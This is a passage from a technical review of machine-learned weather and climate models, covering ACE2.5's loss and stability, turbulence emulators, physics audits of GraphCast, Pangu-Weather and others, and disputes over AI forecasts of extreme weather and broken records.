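| ACE2, trained on ERA5 | 12 hours | 914 | 4 |
| ACE2-SOM | 12 hours | about 400 | 4 |
| ACE2.5 | 1 day, later 3 days | 193 | 4 |

(ACE used an older type of chip than the others, so its hours are not directly comparable.)

### ACE2.5

The latest version, ACE2.5, from November 2026, replaces squared error with the CRPS and a spectral term. It takes daily steps and has a tenth of ACE2's parameters. At the finest scales on its grid, it retains 86 per cent of the variation in ERA5's rainfall, compared with 36 per cent for ACE2.

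The comparison does not isolate the loss, because the two emulators also differ in network and time step and learned from different versions of ERA5. ACE2's version had about 50 per cent more variation in rainfall at the finest scale, so ACE2 had a harder target. Two other results in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* suggest that the loss is still the main cause. A version of ACE2.5 with ACE2's six-hour step retains 94 per cent of the variation, so the longer step is not what restored it. When the researchers trained the new network on squared error, its rainfall was again too smooth, as one would expect if squared error has the wrong optimum.

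The four training runs, each with a different random seed, now also give similar results. Their errors in ten-year averages differ by less than 20 per cent, and all four remain stable for 1,000 years. The researchers conclude that one run is enough. If so, training a usable emulator takes 193 GPU-hours, about a nineteenth of the time needed for ACE2's four runs.

ACE2.5 scores worse than ACE2 on the usual forecast measures, so a developer who ranked the two on weather skill alone would have kept the older model. Five days ahead, a single ACE2.5 forecast of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface is off by 63 metres, compared with 40 for ACE2. Random draws always have larger errors than a mean, but even the average of nine ACE2.5 forecasts is 17 per cent less accurate than ACE2.

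Design choices can also improve weather forecasts while making long runs less accurate. Doubling a network's width improved its weather forecasts but raised its error in ten-year mean temperature from 0.20 K to 0.59 K. Training a network to predict the change in each variable, instead of its new value, also improves weather skill but often causes large biases in long runs.

Even a loss that covers several steps can have side effects. When the researchers trained the older ACE2 over two forecast steps at once, faint bands appeared in its first prediction of humidity near the top of the atmosphere. One possible reason is that a slightly wrong first prediction can lower the error of the second. The bands disappeared when the researchers blocked the second step's error from influencing the first prediction, and ACE2.5 is trained this way.

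### What the new loss did not fix

ACE2.5's ensembles are well calibrated for weather, with a spread that matches their error to within 4 per cent from the third day onward, but they are not well calibrated over years. In its simulations, the planet's average temperature varies too little from year to year, and ERA5's value often lies above the whole simulated range. The training loss does not directly penalize this because it includes no comparison between years.

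The emulator also misuses its CO2 input. The researchers repeated their historical simulations with CO2 held at its 1940 level while ocean temperatures rose as observed. Land should still warm in such a run, because warmer oceans heat and moisten the air that blows over it. But the global warming trend for 1980 to 2019 fell to about half of ERA5's. ACE2 had the same fault. CO2 and ocean temperature rose together over the historical period, so a network can fit the warming over land using either one with little effect on its loss. This is another property that the training data leave undetermined, and more data from the same period would not settle it. The error becomes serious when someone uses the emulator to predict the effect of changing CO2 while ocean temperatures stay fixed.

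Training on a wider range of CO2 levels helps only partly. ACE2-SOM accurately simulated a climate with three times the CO2, a level missing from its training data. But when CO2 rose gradually, the temperature of its stratosphere changed in sudden jumps. Clark and colleagues suspect that the network had linked each range of CO2 to a fixed stratospheric state.

Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, removed CO2 from the network's inputs altogether and hid up to 20 of the others at random during training, so that the network could not rely heavily on any one of them. Hiding inputs raised the training and validation losses but lowered the errors in five-year averages. The losses are not strictly comparable, because predicting from incomplete inputs is harder. For 2015 to 2024, years outside the training data, hiding inputs reduced the emulator's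 underestimate of the warming trend from 0.28 to 0.18 K per decade, but its total atmospheric moisture drifted further from ERA5.

The remaining problem is the best example of overoptimisation in the ACE series. ACE2.5's error in five-year mean temperature levels off by epoch 20 of the main training stage for all four seeds. But in 81-year simulations, the error for the worst starting date keeps growing as training continues, and by epoch 120 it exceeds 1.5 K for two of the four seeds. A developer who chose a model by its five-year simulations, as was done for ACE2, would have missed this growth.

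The researchers stop training at epoch 40, before the validation loss reaches its minimum, and accept less accurate weather forecasts as a result. With longer training, the seeds differ in when the drift begins and how large it gets, so their agreement depends partly on stopping early. The new design has reduced the underlying problem but not removed it.

### Turbulence networks that leave the states they learned

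Turbulence simulators fail sooner, and the cause is easier to study because researchers can check each step against an accurate solver. Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attractor*, trained networks to predict turbulence in a box with 128 grid points along each side. As in Lorenz '63, the real flow stays on an attractor. A standard network trained on one-step squared error left the attractor and failed after a median of 21 steps, about the time a large eddy takes to turn over. By then its flow's energy had grown more than sevenfold. Chaos can't explain this, since it would increase a 5 per cent error to only about 14 per cent over the same time.

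Dai and colleagues then gave the solver and the network the same slightly disturbed states and measured the factor by which one step multiplied each disturbance:

| Disturbance | Solver | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Random, mostly fine-scale | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| Shaped like the network's own errors | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Fastest-growing one found for each | 1.04 | 2.86 |

The real flow removes more than half of a fine-scale disturbance in one step, while the network removes none and nearly triples some disturbances that the flow would barely change. Across seven versions of the network, those that amplified disturbances most failed soonest, while one-step error did not predict failure. Seven is a small sample, but the result fits what Park and colleagues found for Lorenz '63.

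Developers often try to prevent such failures by adding noise to the training states or by including several rollout steps in the loss, as in GraphCast. Both methods train the network on disturbed states but still use the future of the undisturbed state as the target. This target is nearly correct for fine-scale noise, which the real flow would soon erase. But networks also make broader errors, and the real flow would carry most of such an error forward, so the target wrongly trains the network to remove it.

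Dai and colleagues instead ran the solver from each disturbed state and used the result as the target. Some of the states came from the network's own rollouts, and others from a search for disturbances that would make it fail. Training on just 242 such states, each followed for four steps, raised the median time to failure from 21 steps to 721. The best of the other methods they tested reached 110. A similar amount of new data from ordinary simulations gave only 47, so the choice of states mattered far more than the quantity of data. The improved network had the highest one-step validation loss of any network with its architecture, 1.7 times that of the standard one.

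This method supplies some of the same information as a Jacobian, because each example shows how the true system responds to a disturbance. It needs only a few hundred solver runs, but the solver must be able to start from any state. Developers who train an emulator of a physics-based model already have such a solver, but those who train on ERA5 cannot rerun the real atmosphere and would have to use a weather model, with its errors.

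The test for failure also matters, because a simulation can fail while its energy stays realistic. One version, trained only on states from its own rollouts, kept its energy in a realistic range for 674 steps, but its flow had practically stopped by step 86. It would have ranked just behind the best network if judged by energy alone.

The best network lasted 721 steps, but its statistics were wrong. Within the first 200 steps, its enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid rotates, was already 7.4 times too high. A second type of network still froze after 35 steps. All the tests used fairly weak turbulence.

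### Spectral losses and random sampling

The standard network also predicts the smallest eddies badly, and at some scales its error is three times as large as the motion. Squared error gives these eddies almost no weight because they contain little energy. Dai and colleagues find that this error distorts the statistics of a long run but does not determine when the run fails.

One proposed remedy, which they cite but do not test, is the binned spectral power loss of Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik. It groups waves into bands of similar length and compares the power in each band with that of the true flow. Like the amplitude loss that Yan and colleagues used for rain, it must be combined with a loss that is sensitive to position. A spectral term computed only on ordinary training states includes no examples of recovery from a disturbed state, so it should improve the statistics more reliably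 than the stability. The two are partly linked, however, since ACE2.5 without its spectral term became noisier and drifted over the decades.

Generative models offer another way to keep small scales realistic. *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (Zhou, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) compared several on two fluid flows and a simplified climate model. These generative models can produce the next state with or without adding fresh random noise during generation. Predictions made without the noise had lower pointwise errors but were smoother. Adding noise restored the fine detail, but then only an average over several runs was as accurate at each point. A user can therefore trade pointwise accuracy for realism after training, without changing the loss. However, generating one state can be orders of magnitude slower than making a single deterministic prediction.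 In a simulation of 146,000 steps, that could remove much of an emulator's speed advantage over a physics-based model.

### Networks inside a climate model

A hybrid climate model uses a conventional solver for the large-scale flow and a network for processes too small for the solver's grid, such as storms and turbulence. Researchers can test the network offline, by comparing its predictions with stored data, or online, by running it inside the climate model. In an online test, the network's errors change the simulated atmosphere, which becomes the network's next input.

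*ClimSim-Online* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) provides data and software for both tests. The data come from a climate model that runs a small, detailed cloud simulation inside every grid column. The network must predict the inner simulation's effect from 124 numbers describing the column. Ten simulated years give 5.7 billion examples, one per column every 20 minutes. Producing them took about 9,800 GPU-hours, roughly fifty times the compute used to train ACE2.5.

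Offline scores treat these examples as independent, and each one starts from a state that the full physics-based model produced. Like one-step training in turbulence, these scores therefore leave out the states that the network's own errors create. A year contains 26,280 steps of 20 minutes, so even a very small bias can accumulate. Yu and colleagues judge online runs by their climate statistics, such as the average state of the atmosphere over a year. They note that some hybrid models have run stably with realistic geography, but that none was yet stable enough for operational use.

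Better offline accuracy alone may not close the gap. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that compressing the inputs to exclude those that merely correlate with the outcome may make online runs more accurate. These correlated inputs can improve the offline score for the same reason that CO2 helped ACE2 follow the historical warming, but they can cause wrong predictions once the network's own errors have changed the simulated atmosphere.

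## Audits of the physics in published forecasts

Anyone can download finished forecasts and check them for properties that the training loss did not include. This takes less computing than retraining a network to answer a single question, and one audit can cover many models. But an audit gives weaker evidence about causes than retraining does, because published models differ in loss, data, network and time step at the same time.

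*On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) was an early audit of Pangu-Weather. It found that the model's forecasts lost fine-scale energy as lead time grew. From the forecasts' spectra, Bonavita inferred weaknesses in how they related wind to pressure and in the strength of the divergent wind relative to the rotational wind. The spectra also differed somewhat from those of ECMWF's ensemble mean, so Pangu-Weather was not simply predicting the mean outcome at each lead time.

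### Conservation and balance

Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, so adding it up over the globe gives the mass of the atmosphere. Subtracting the water vapour leaves the mass of dry air, which has practically no sources or sinks over ten days, so any steady trend in a forecast's dry air mass is an error. Water and energy enter and leave the atmosphere, so Kasteleyn and colleagues compare the forecast trends in both with those in ERA5 over the same days.

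Other tests check whether the variables are consistent with each other. Away from the equator, large-scale wind blows roughly along lines of equal pressure, and faster where pressure changes more steeply. A forecast with a deep low but weak winds around it would violate this relationship, called geostrophic balance. Hydrostatic balance relates the temperature of a layer of air between two pressure levels to its thickness. Warming the layer between 850 and 500 hPa by 1 K thickens it by about 15 metres.

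The atmosphere departs from geostrophic balance around storms and fronts, and ERA5 does not satisfy either balance exactly. A good forecast should therefore be about as unbalanced as ERA5. Kasteleyn and colleagues report the excess imbalance, the forecast's typical departure from balance minus ERA5's.

### Five models over ten days

Kasteleyn and colleagues ran their tests on WeatherBench 2's archive, with one forecast for each day of 2020. Here are their main results, with drifts measured over the full ten days:

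| | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective resolution at 12 hours (km) | 112 | 320 | 269 | 334 | 315 |
| Effective resolution at 10 days (km) | 112 | 1,127 | 505 | 3,128 | 315 |
| Water drift relative to ERA5 (% per day) | −0.10 | +0.18 | −0.27 | n/a | +0.02 |
| Energy drift relative to ERA5 (% per day) | −0.010 | −0.002 | −0.018 | n/a | +0.003 |
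| Excess geostrophic imbalance at 10 days (m/s) | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 28.8 | −0.5 |
| Excess hydrostatic imbalance at 10 days (m²/s²) | −1.7 | −19.5 | −12.3 | −33.6 | −11.9 |

GraphCast's forecasts blur steadily, and by day ten they contain less than half of ERA5's wind energy at wavelengths just below 1,127 km. An appendix gives 1,251 km for the same threshold, so the figure is uncertain by perhaps 10 per cent. Over the ten days, the amount of water in GraphCast's atmosphere also rises by almost 2 per cent, while the amount in Pangu-Weather's falls by nearly 3 per cent.

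Physics-based models do not always obey conservation laws better than learned ones. The physics-based HRES, for example, drifts in energy about four times as fast as GraphCast. Kasteleyn and colleagues point out that developers of operational weather models aim mainly for accuracy over days and don't need budgets that close over years.

The fault is different in FuXi, another learned model, which loses energy at intermediate scales but gains spurious energy at the finest ones, possibly as noise between neighbouring grid points. That noise may also explain its very large geostrophic imbalance. The test calculates a balanced wind from differences in the height of a pressure surface, so small errors in height can look like a complete loss of balance between wind and pressure. At 45 degrees latitude, a false difference of 10 metres over 50 km implies a wind of about 19 metres per second.

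Garg and colleagues found a related problem when they compared ten AI models. They measured how well each model conserves total kinetic energy over 15 days, on a scale where 1 means no drift. Eight models scored at least 0.84, but FuXi scored 0.02 and FengWu scored 0.01. Both rank in the top three for RMSE of the 500 hPa height at most lead times, so a developer choosing by RMSE would have shortlisted the two models with the most drift.

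### Hybrids that keep their detail

NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned components, remains stable on most of these tests. Kasteleyn and colleagues estimate that it costs about six times as much to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather.

Some of NeuralGCM's good results are weaker than they look. The model keeps the detail it has, but its grid is coarser than the other models' and cannot represent waves shorter than 315 km. The archive contains no surface pressure for NeuralGCM, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's, and the model's almost perfect conservation of dry air is therefore largely ERA5's. They acknowledge this problem, which matters much less for water and energy.

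Defining effective resolution by whether a forecast keeps half of ERA5's energy also favours NeuralGCM. If the threshold is 90 per cent, NeuralGCM's resolution at ten days is 2,502 km, coarser than Pangu-Weather's 1,668 km. Kasteleyn and colleagues reject the stricter threshold partly because it ranks NeuralGCM below a purely learned model, which is circular reasoning. But NeuralGCM is still far ahead with a threshold of 70 per cent, and on a measure of spectral error that uses no threshold. The solver may not account for all of this lead, since NeuralGCM's training loss also includes a spectral term.

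*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project, which is supported by the World Meteorological Organization and collects ten-day forecasts from physics-based, learned and hybrid models. Eleven institutions have contributed so far. The forecasts start on 122 dates in 2024, a year chosen to fall outside most models' training data. The first results use analyses from five centres as the truth, so that no centre's own model has an unfair advantage.

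All the learned models in the project train on squared error, and by day ten all of them have lost substantial energy at wavelengths below about 2,000 km. How much they lose seems to depend on how far their training forecasts extend:

- The China Meteorological Administration fine-tuned its model on forecasts of up to ten days. It has the lowest RMSE for 500 hPa temperature after day seven, but its energy loss begins at about 8,000 km, the scale of planetary waves. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues write that its forecasts resemble an ensemble mean.
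- Germany's weather service trained its model on single three-hour steps. Its forecasts keep the most energy over a broad range of scales, but their errors grow faster than those of the other learned models.

Theory predicts this pattern, because a loss that covers longer lead times rewards more smoothing. The German model also has a finer grid and different training data, so the comparison is not controlled.

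The project's hybrids come from the Canadian, British and European centres. Each runs a physics-based model and continually pulls its largest waves, those longer than 2,000 or 2,500 km, towards a learned forecast, while the smaller scales evolve under the physical equations. The hybrids keep much more fine-scale variability than the learned forecasts that guide them. Their temperature errors are 0.1 to 0.2 K higher, apparently because of the restored detail, and the Canadian and British hybrids roughly match ECMWF's physics-based model.

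The method also passes on some of the guide's faults. The Canadian hybrid inherits a gradual cooling from its learned guide, and the hybrids lose some energy near the wavelength where the guidance stops. A physics-based core does not guarantee a realistic spectrum either. Brazil's physics-based model damps a wide range of scales, which McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute to excessive numerical dissipation.

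### Too well balanced

Garg and colleagues combined the geostrophic and hydrostatic tests with two other balance tests into a physical consistency score between 0 and 1. One of the other tests checks that the wind spreads out or converges much less than it rotates, and the second checks that the wind's change with height matches the temperature gradient. Across the ten models, the score had a correlation of −0.86 with spectral fidelity, a measure of how closely a forecast's spectrum matches ERA5's. Garg and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which a model loses physical consistency as it gains realistic detail.

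The trade-off depends on treating a higher consistency score as better. ERA5 scores only about 0.55, because fronts, jet streaks and gravity waves upset the balances. Smoothing removes those features, so a blurred forecast can score above ERA5. FengWu has the highest consistency score at day five, 0.67, and the worst spectral fidelity. Garg and colleagues warn that a score well above 0.55 would indicate overly constrained dynamics.

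A fairer measure is the distance from ERA5's score in either direction. With this measure, the apparent conflict between realistic detail and realistic balance disappears. In the day-five figures, the correlation between spectral fidelity and that distance is about −0.6, so models with better spectra also tend to have more realistic balance. Without FengWu the correlation is only about −0.3, and ten models are too few to say much more.

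Some sharp models do have a balance problem. Atlas, a diffusion model from Nvidia, keeps an almost perfect spectrum to day 15, but its consistency score falls to 0.40. AIFS-ENS scores 0.47 at day five, mainly because its winds spread out and converge too much. This agrees with Kim and Yoon's finding that the model's small-scale winds have the flat spectrum of random noise. Garg and colleagues suggest that Atlas learns the right energy for each variable separately but not the links between variables. The loss alone can't explain this, because an ideal diffusion model would learn the links too. Imperfect training and errors that build up over many steps seem more likely causes.

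At ten days, every model in Kasteleyn and colleagues' table is closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5 is, and they take the learned models' results as a sign of smoothing. But they also say that ERA5's imbalance comes mainly from data assimilation and interpolation between levels. If so, a network with a smaller imbalance may partly be leaving out an artefact of ERA5. The imbalances are small in any case, since GraphCast's corresponds to about 2 metres of layer thickness.

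ERA5 can also distort comparisons between models, because a network trained on ERA5 has an advantage in any test that treats it as the truth. Against ERA5, Pangu-Weather seems to reproduce the change of temperature with height better than HRES does, but HRES does better when Kasteleyn and colleagues use ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference.

The summary scores built from these tests are also proxies. Garg and colleagues combine the consistency score with five other measures to rank the models overall, so excess balance raises a model's rank. They show that the ranking hardly changes under five sets of weights, but no choice of positive weights would correct a measure whose direction is wrong. One of the other five measures is effective resolution, which they define as the finest scale that still has half of ERA5's energy. Noise can satisfy that definition. FengWu gets a perfect value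 at day 15, when its spectrum is the worst of all. For GraphCast at day five, the definition gives roughly 150 km, while Kasteleyn and colleagues get 870 km by looking for the first scale that falls below half.

### Whether RMSE tracks physics

Kasteleyn and colleagues tested whether Pangu-Weather's daily forecasts for 2020 had better physics when their RMSE was lower. If they reliably did, separate audits would add little. The test compared the RMSE of two variables with eight of the team's physics measures at three lead times. Of the 48 rank correlations, all but three are below 0.3 in absolute value. The exceptions, the largest of which is 0.49, concern the shape of the spectrum. Kasteleyn and colleagues conclude that their framework measures something independent of RMSE.

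Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, found the opposite. Their benchmark covers 820 extreme events from 2022 to 2025: 314 of heat, 106 of cold, 275 of heavy precipitation and 125 landfalling tropical cyclones. They calculate 25 physical diagnostics, such as the rotation of the wind or the convergence of moisture, from each forecast and from ERA5. Ten apply to every event, and the rest are specific to a type of event. The error $E$ in each diagnostic becomes a score,

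$$q=100\,e^{-(E/S)^2},$$

where $S$ is a fixed scale for that diagnostic. An error equal to $S$ gives a score of 37.

The audit covered six AI models and the Global Forecast System (GFS), the physics-based model of the US weather service. In all 28 combinations of model and event type, forecasts with lower RMSE tended to have higher Physics Scores. The median correlation across models ranges from 0.53 for precipitation to 0.87 for cyclones.

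The two studies use "physics" for different things. Kasteleyn and colleagues check whether a forecast has the right amount of energy or degree of balance over the whole globe, so a forecast can pass with a storm in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues compare each diagnostic with ERA5, point by point for most events, so a misplaced feature lowers the score. In Ben-Bouallègue's terms, the Physics Score mainly measures functional realism, or closeness to the outcome, for quantities derived from the forecast.

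A score of this kind has much of RMSE's bias toward smooth forecasts. The overall Physics Score uses only the ten shared diagnostics. Eight of them are linear in the forecast fields, so calculating one of these eight from the averaged fields gives the same result as calculating it for each field and then averaging. The conditional mean of the fields therefore also has the lowest expected squared error for those eight diagnostics.

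Both Wang and colleagues and Garg and colleagues tested the same six AI models, and their results fit this explanation:

| Model | Spectral fidelity, day 5 | Overall Physics Score | Score for cyclone circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 0.98 | 35.5 | 81.7 |
| Aurora | 0.80 | 42.6 | 87.2 |
| SFNO | 0.68 | 38.0 | 81.8 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.66 | 42.1 | 80.0 |
| GraphCast | 0.62 | 42.4 | 83.4 |
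| FengWu | 0.34 | 46.0 | 69.7 |

FengWu has the worst spectrum but the best overall Physics Score. FourCastNet 3, which Wang and colleagues ran as a single ensemble member, has the best spectrum and the worst overall score. The last column covers the wind around a cyclone, measured from the forecast storm's own centre, so it does not penalize errors in the storm's position. On this measure, FengWu falls to last place and FourCastNet 3 moves above Pangu-Weather.

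GFS solves the physical equations but comes last overall with 26.8, partly because it starts from its own analysis and not from ERA5. Scoring it against its own analyses raises the total only to 30.3, still below every AI model's score against ERA5. Wang and colleagues describe the score as agreement with ERA5's structures and do not claim that AI models have better physics in general.

The choice of forecasts also affects the correlations. Pangu-Weather's blurring probably varies too little from day to day at a fixed lead time to correlate with anything. Extreme events differ much more in difficulty, and a hard event raises the errors in temperature and wind and in everything calculated from them. Cyclones also differ in how many lead times they have, with some storms having only a few short ones and others as many as 20. Storms with only short forecasts will have both low errors and high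 scores, which may partly explain why the correlation for cyclones is so high.

Comparing rankings shows whether the model with the lowest RMSE also has the best physics. Wang and colleagues find that the seven systems rank in the same order by RMSE and by Physics Score for heat and for precipitation. The rank correlation is lowest for cyclones, at 0.70, with Aurora leading on circulation and GraphCast on the warmth of the storm's core. The ranking can reverse under tests that ignore position. In WP-MIP, for example, the learned model with the lowest RMSE at late lead times is also the smoothest.

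Individual forecasts show that RMSE can miss large differences even under Wang and colleagues' definition. For the tropical cyclone Meari in August 2022, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had errors within 10 per cent of each other in each of 15 fields, but their Physics Scores were 38.8 and 29.3. In a heat event in August 2024, Aurora's field errors were about 26 per cent larger than FourCastNet 3's, yet its Physics Score was 59, against 46 for FourCastNet 3. Wang and colleagues picked these cases because the gaps were large, so they don't show that such gaps are common. The size of the gap also depends on the scoring settings, and under one alternative they tried, the gap for Meari shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.7.

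### Disturbing the forecast

All these audits examine how a forecast looks, but a model could produce realistic maps and still respond wrongly to a change, as the networks trained on Lorenz '63 did. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) tests Pangu-Weather's responses in four standard experiments, each of which adds a local disturbance and follows its effects. It concludes that the model "encodes realistic physics for the experiments considered here".

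That is good evidence that Pangu-Weather has learned more than how to produce typical weather maps. It is less informative about accuracy, because Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. They also remark that the network is very forgiving in ways that physics-based models are not. This is convenient for experimenters, but it may mean that the network will keep running from a starting state that no atmosphere could have.

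Their result is compatible with the faults Bonavita found in the same model, because a network can respond sensibly to a strong local disturbance and still lose fine detail in an ordinary forecast.

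## Storms and record heat: case studies against statistical verification

Researchers disagree about whether AI models can forecast extreme weather. Case studies of storms and a global count of broken records have found that AI forecasts underestimate the most severe weather. Several statisticians reply that these studies compare a forecast of the average outcome with a simulation of one possible outcome, and that AI ensembles now predict record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The dispute mixes two problems, because training on squared error makes forecasts of extremes too weak even in a perfectly trained network, and a network may also fail on events unlike any in its training data.

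### Storms in the right place with weak winds

Storm Ciarán is the best-known case. Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, found that AI models captured the storm's general structure, including two separate regions of strong wind. According to Ben-Bouallègue's summary, the models predicted the track well but generally underestimated the strongest winds and sometimes misrepresented the processes that strengthened the storm. Charlton-Perez and colleagues asked whether the wind errors arose because the models did not reproduce the balance between wind and pressure. The height fields of all the AI models were unphysically rough at the smallest scales, but that alone does not explain why the forecast winds were too weak.

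Other case studies also report such limitations, particularly in the intensity of extreme events. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), which disputes the usual conclusion, cites work by Dacre and colleagues (2026) as one example.

For tropical cyclones, AI models also forecast position better than strength. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 peer-reviewed studies, reports that three AI models matched the American GFS on the track of Hurricane Helene in 2024 but made its winds too weak. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) describes a common correction, in which forecasters compare the predicted cyclone with the real one when the forecast becomes available and add the difference to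 the rest of the forecast. With some physics-based models, they reduce this correction to zero at longer lead times. The AI models' intensity biases were so large and persistent that the evaluation recommends keeping the full correction throughout.

Smoothing is only part of the cause, because cyclones are already too weak in the analyses the networks learn from. Messori and colleagues note that a verdict on cyclone intensity can reverse when researchers switch the reference from ERA5 to best-track data, the official record of each storm's position and strength.

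Case studies of the same event can also reach opposite conclusions. For the North American freeze of February 2021, one study in the review found that the AI model Aurora fell further behind GFS as lead time increased. Another found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES at several lead times. The models and the baselines differ, so both results may be correct, but neither is strong evidence about AI models in general.

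A case study can show how a forecast fails. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the US High Plains, and the temperature fell by 13.8 °C in ten seconds. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models missed the extreme temperature gradient. The researchers who studied the event speculate that the networks had learned how fast fronts usually move. If so, the AI models timed this front well because it moved at a typical speed, and the same reliance on typical fronts may have caused them to miss its unusual gradient.

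### A global count of broken records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses a large sample instead of single events. It defines the records as the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, for each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica. ERA5 values for 2020 broke the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991 times and the wind records 53,345 times.

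Over all days of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi generally had a lower RMSE than HRES, and so did Pangu-Weather for wind. On the record-breaking cases, HRES had the lowest RMSE at nearly all lead times, with the largest advantage in short forecasts. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record. Forecasts for 2018 showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

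### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the days on which an extreme occurred can favour a bad forecaster. Suppose that on a certain kind of summer day the temperature will reach 34, 36, 38 or 40 °C, each with equal chance, and that the local record is 39 °C. Three forecasters know this much and nothing more:

| Forecast | RMSE on all such days (°C) | RMSE on record days (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the mean, 37 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
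| One of the four values at random | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Always 40 | 3.7 | 0 |

A forecaster who always predicts a record has the worst score over all days and a perfect score on record days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The best possible forecast of the mean is three degrees too low every time the record is broken, and it would be further off if the extreme value were higher. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore object in *Beyond the record* that an underestimate which grows with the record margin does not prove that a model's forecasts have a ceiling, because an ideal conditional mean can produce one too.

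Wessel and colleagues make a related argument that HRES does well on records because it is a single simulation and so does not shrink towards the mean. The table shows that this explanation is incomplete, because a simulation drawn at random from the possible outcomes is also three degrees too low on average when the record is broken, and its RMSE is higher than that of the mean. A sharp forecast has an advantage on record days only if it follows the outcome more closely than a random draw would.

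The one-variable formula for squared error shows how that can happen. Suppose two forecasts contain the same information and each has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. One varies as much as the outcome, and the other is shrunk to 0.9 times that amplitude. If everything is normally distributed, the shrunken forecast has a slightly lower RMSE over all days, at 0.44 standard deviations of the outcome against 0.45. But on days when the outcome is three standard deviations above average, the shrunken forecast falls short by 0.57 on average and the full-amplitude one by only 0.30, so the ranking reverses. Both shortfalls grow as the outcome becomes more extreme.

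HRES probably follows short-range weather more closely than a random member of ECMWF's ensemble, because it starts from ECMWF's best estimate of the current atmosphere. Wessel and colleagues report that HRES was above the ensemble mean in more than 80 per cent of record-breaking cases in 2022. A random member would be above the mean about half the time. HRES also had a finer grid than the ensemble in 2022, which may account for part of the difference.

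Zhang and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran two further tests. The first compared precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that a model predicted. They raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts in steps and recalculated both figures each time, to offset some of the damping. HRES still had higher precision at the same recall. The second test used only cases in which HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both predicted a record, so the selection did not depend on the outcome. HRES again had the lower error.

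These tests are better evidence than the errors on record days, but the precision test also has a weakness. The main comparison scores the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, but takes the records from ERA5 for both. The operational analysis exceeded ERA5's wind records 338,235 times in 2020, more than six times as often as ERA5 did. At a place where the operational analysis is always windier than ERA5, it will break ERA5's record repeatedly, and HRES can easily predict those "records".

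Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, scoring all three against the same operational analysis. HRES again had the lowest error on record-breaking events. They report that GraphCast's operational version had been fine-tuned on analyses from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year, which should have helped it.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and varied the reference. In two-day forecasts of record heat and cold, all three AI models had a lower RMSE than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest RMSE when measured against the operational analysis. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference. Zhang and colleagues' result for wind therefore depends less on the reference than their result for temperature, but it still depends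 on how the cases are selected, because the AI models did better than HRES against ERA5 when both they and HRES had predicted a record.

### Comparing a smooth forecast with a sharp one

One way to compare the two kinds of forecast fairly is optimal blurring, which smooths both as much as squared error rewards. It multiplies the waves in a forecast at each spatial scale by the factor that gives the lowest squared error. A model then gains nothing from having shrunk its forecasts beforehand, and only its correlation with the outcome at each scale affects the ranking. GraphCast kept part of its lead over HRES in a check of this kind. But optimal blurring helps little with extremes, because it turns every uncertain storm into a weak one.

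Gneiting and colleagues measure how well the order of the forecast values matches the outcomes, ignoring the size of the values. They collect a year of forecasts and outcomes for one place, one variable and one lead time. Isotonic distributional regression then assigns a probability distribution to each forecast value. It chooses the distributions that give the lowest average CRPS without letting a higher forecast lead to a lower distribution. This lowest average is the potential CRPS. It is zero only if each forecast value always has the same outcome and the outcome never falls as the forecast rises.

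Suppose a damped model predicts 31 °C before days that reach 35 °C, and lower values before all cooler days. Its raw forecasts for the hot days are 4 °C too low, but this error does not worsen its potential CRPS, because a user who knew the model's record could read 31 as 35. In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, different error measures ranked the forecasts of the mean, the median and the 90th percentile differently, but all three had a potential CRPS of 3.52.

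The measure also seems realistic, because for HRES it closely matches the CRPS of ECMWF's actual ensemble at the same places and lead times. When Gneiting and colleagues started all the models from ECMWF's analysis and used that analysis as the truth, GraphCast did best for pressure, temperature and wind. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES for pressure and wind but did worse than HRES for temperature.

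Biegert and colleagues extend the method to extremes by scoring the same kind of distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS. This score also counts days without an extreme, so it penalizes false alarms. They applied it to about 20 million forecast-outcome pairs from 2020 for each variable and lead time. For monthly records of pressure, temperature, wind and rain, GraphCast scored better than HRES at every lead time. The ranking of the models hardly changed as the threshold rose from ordinary values to records.

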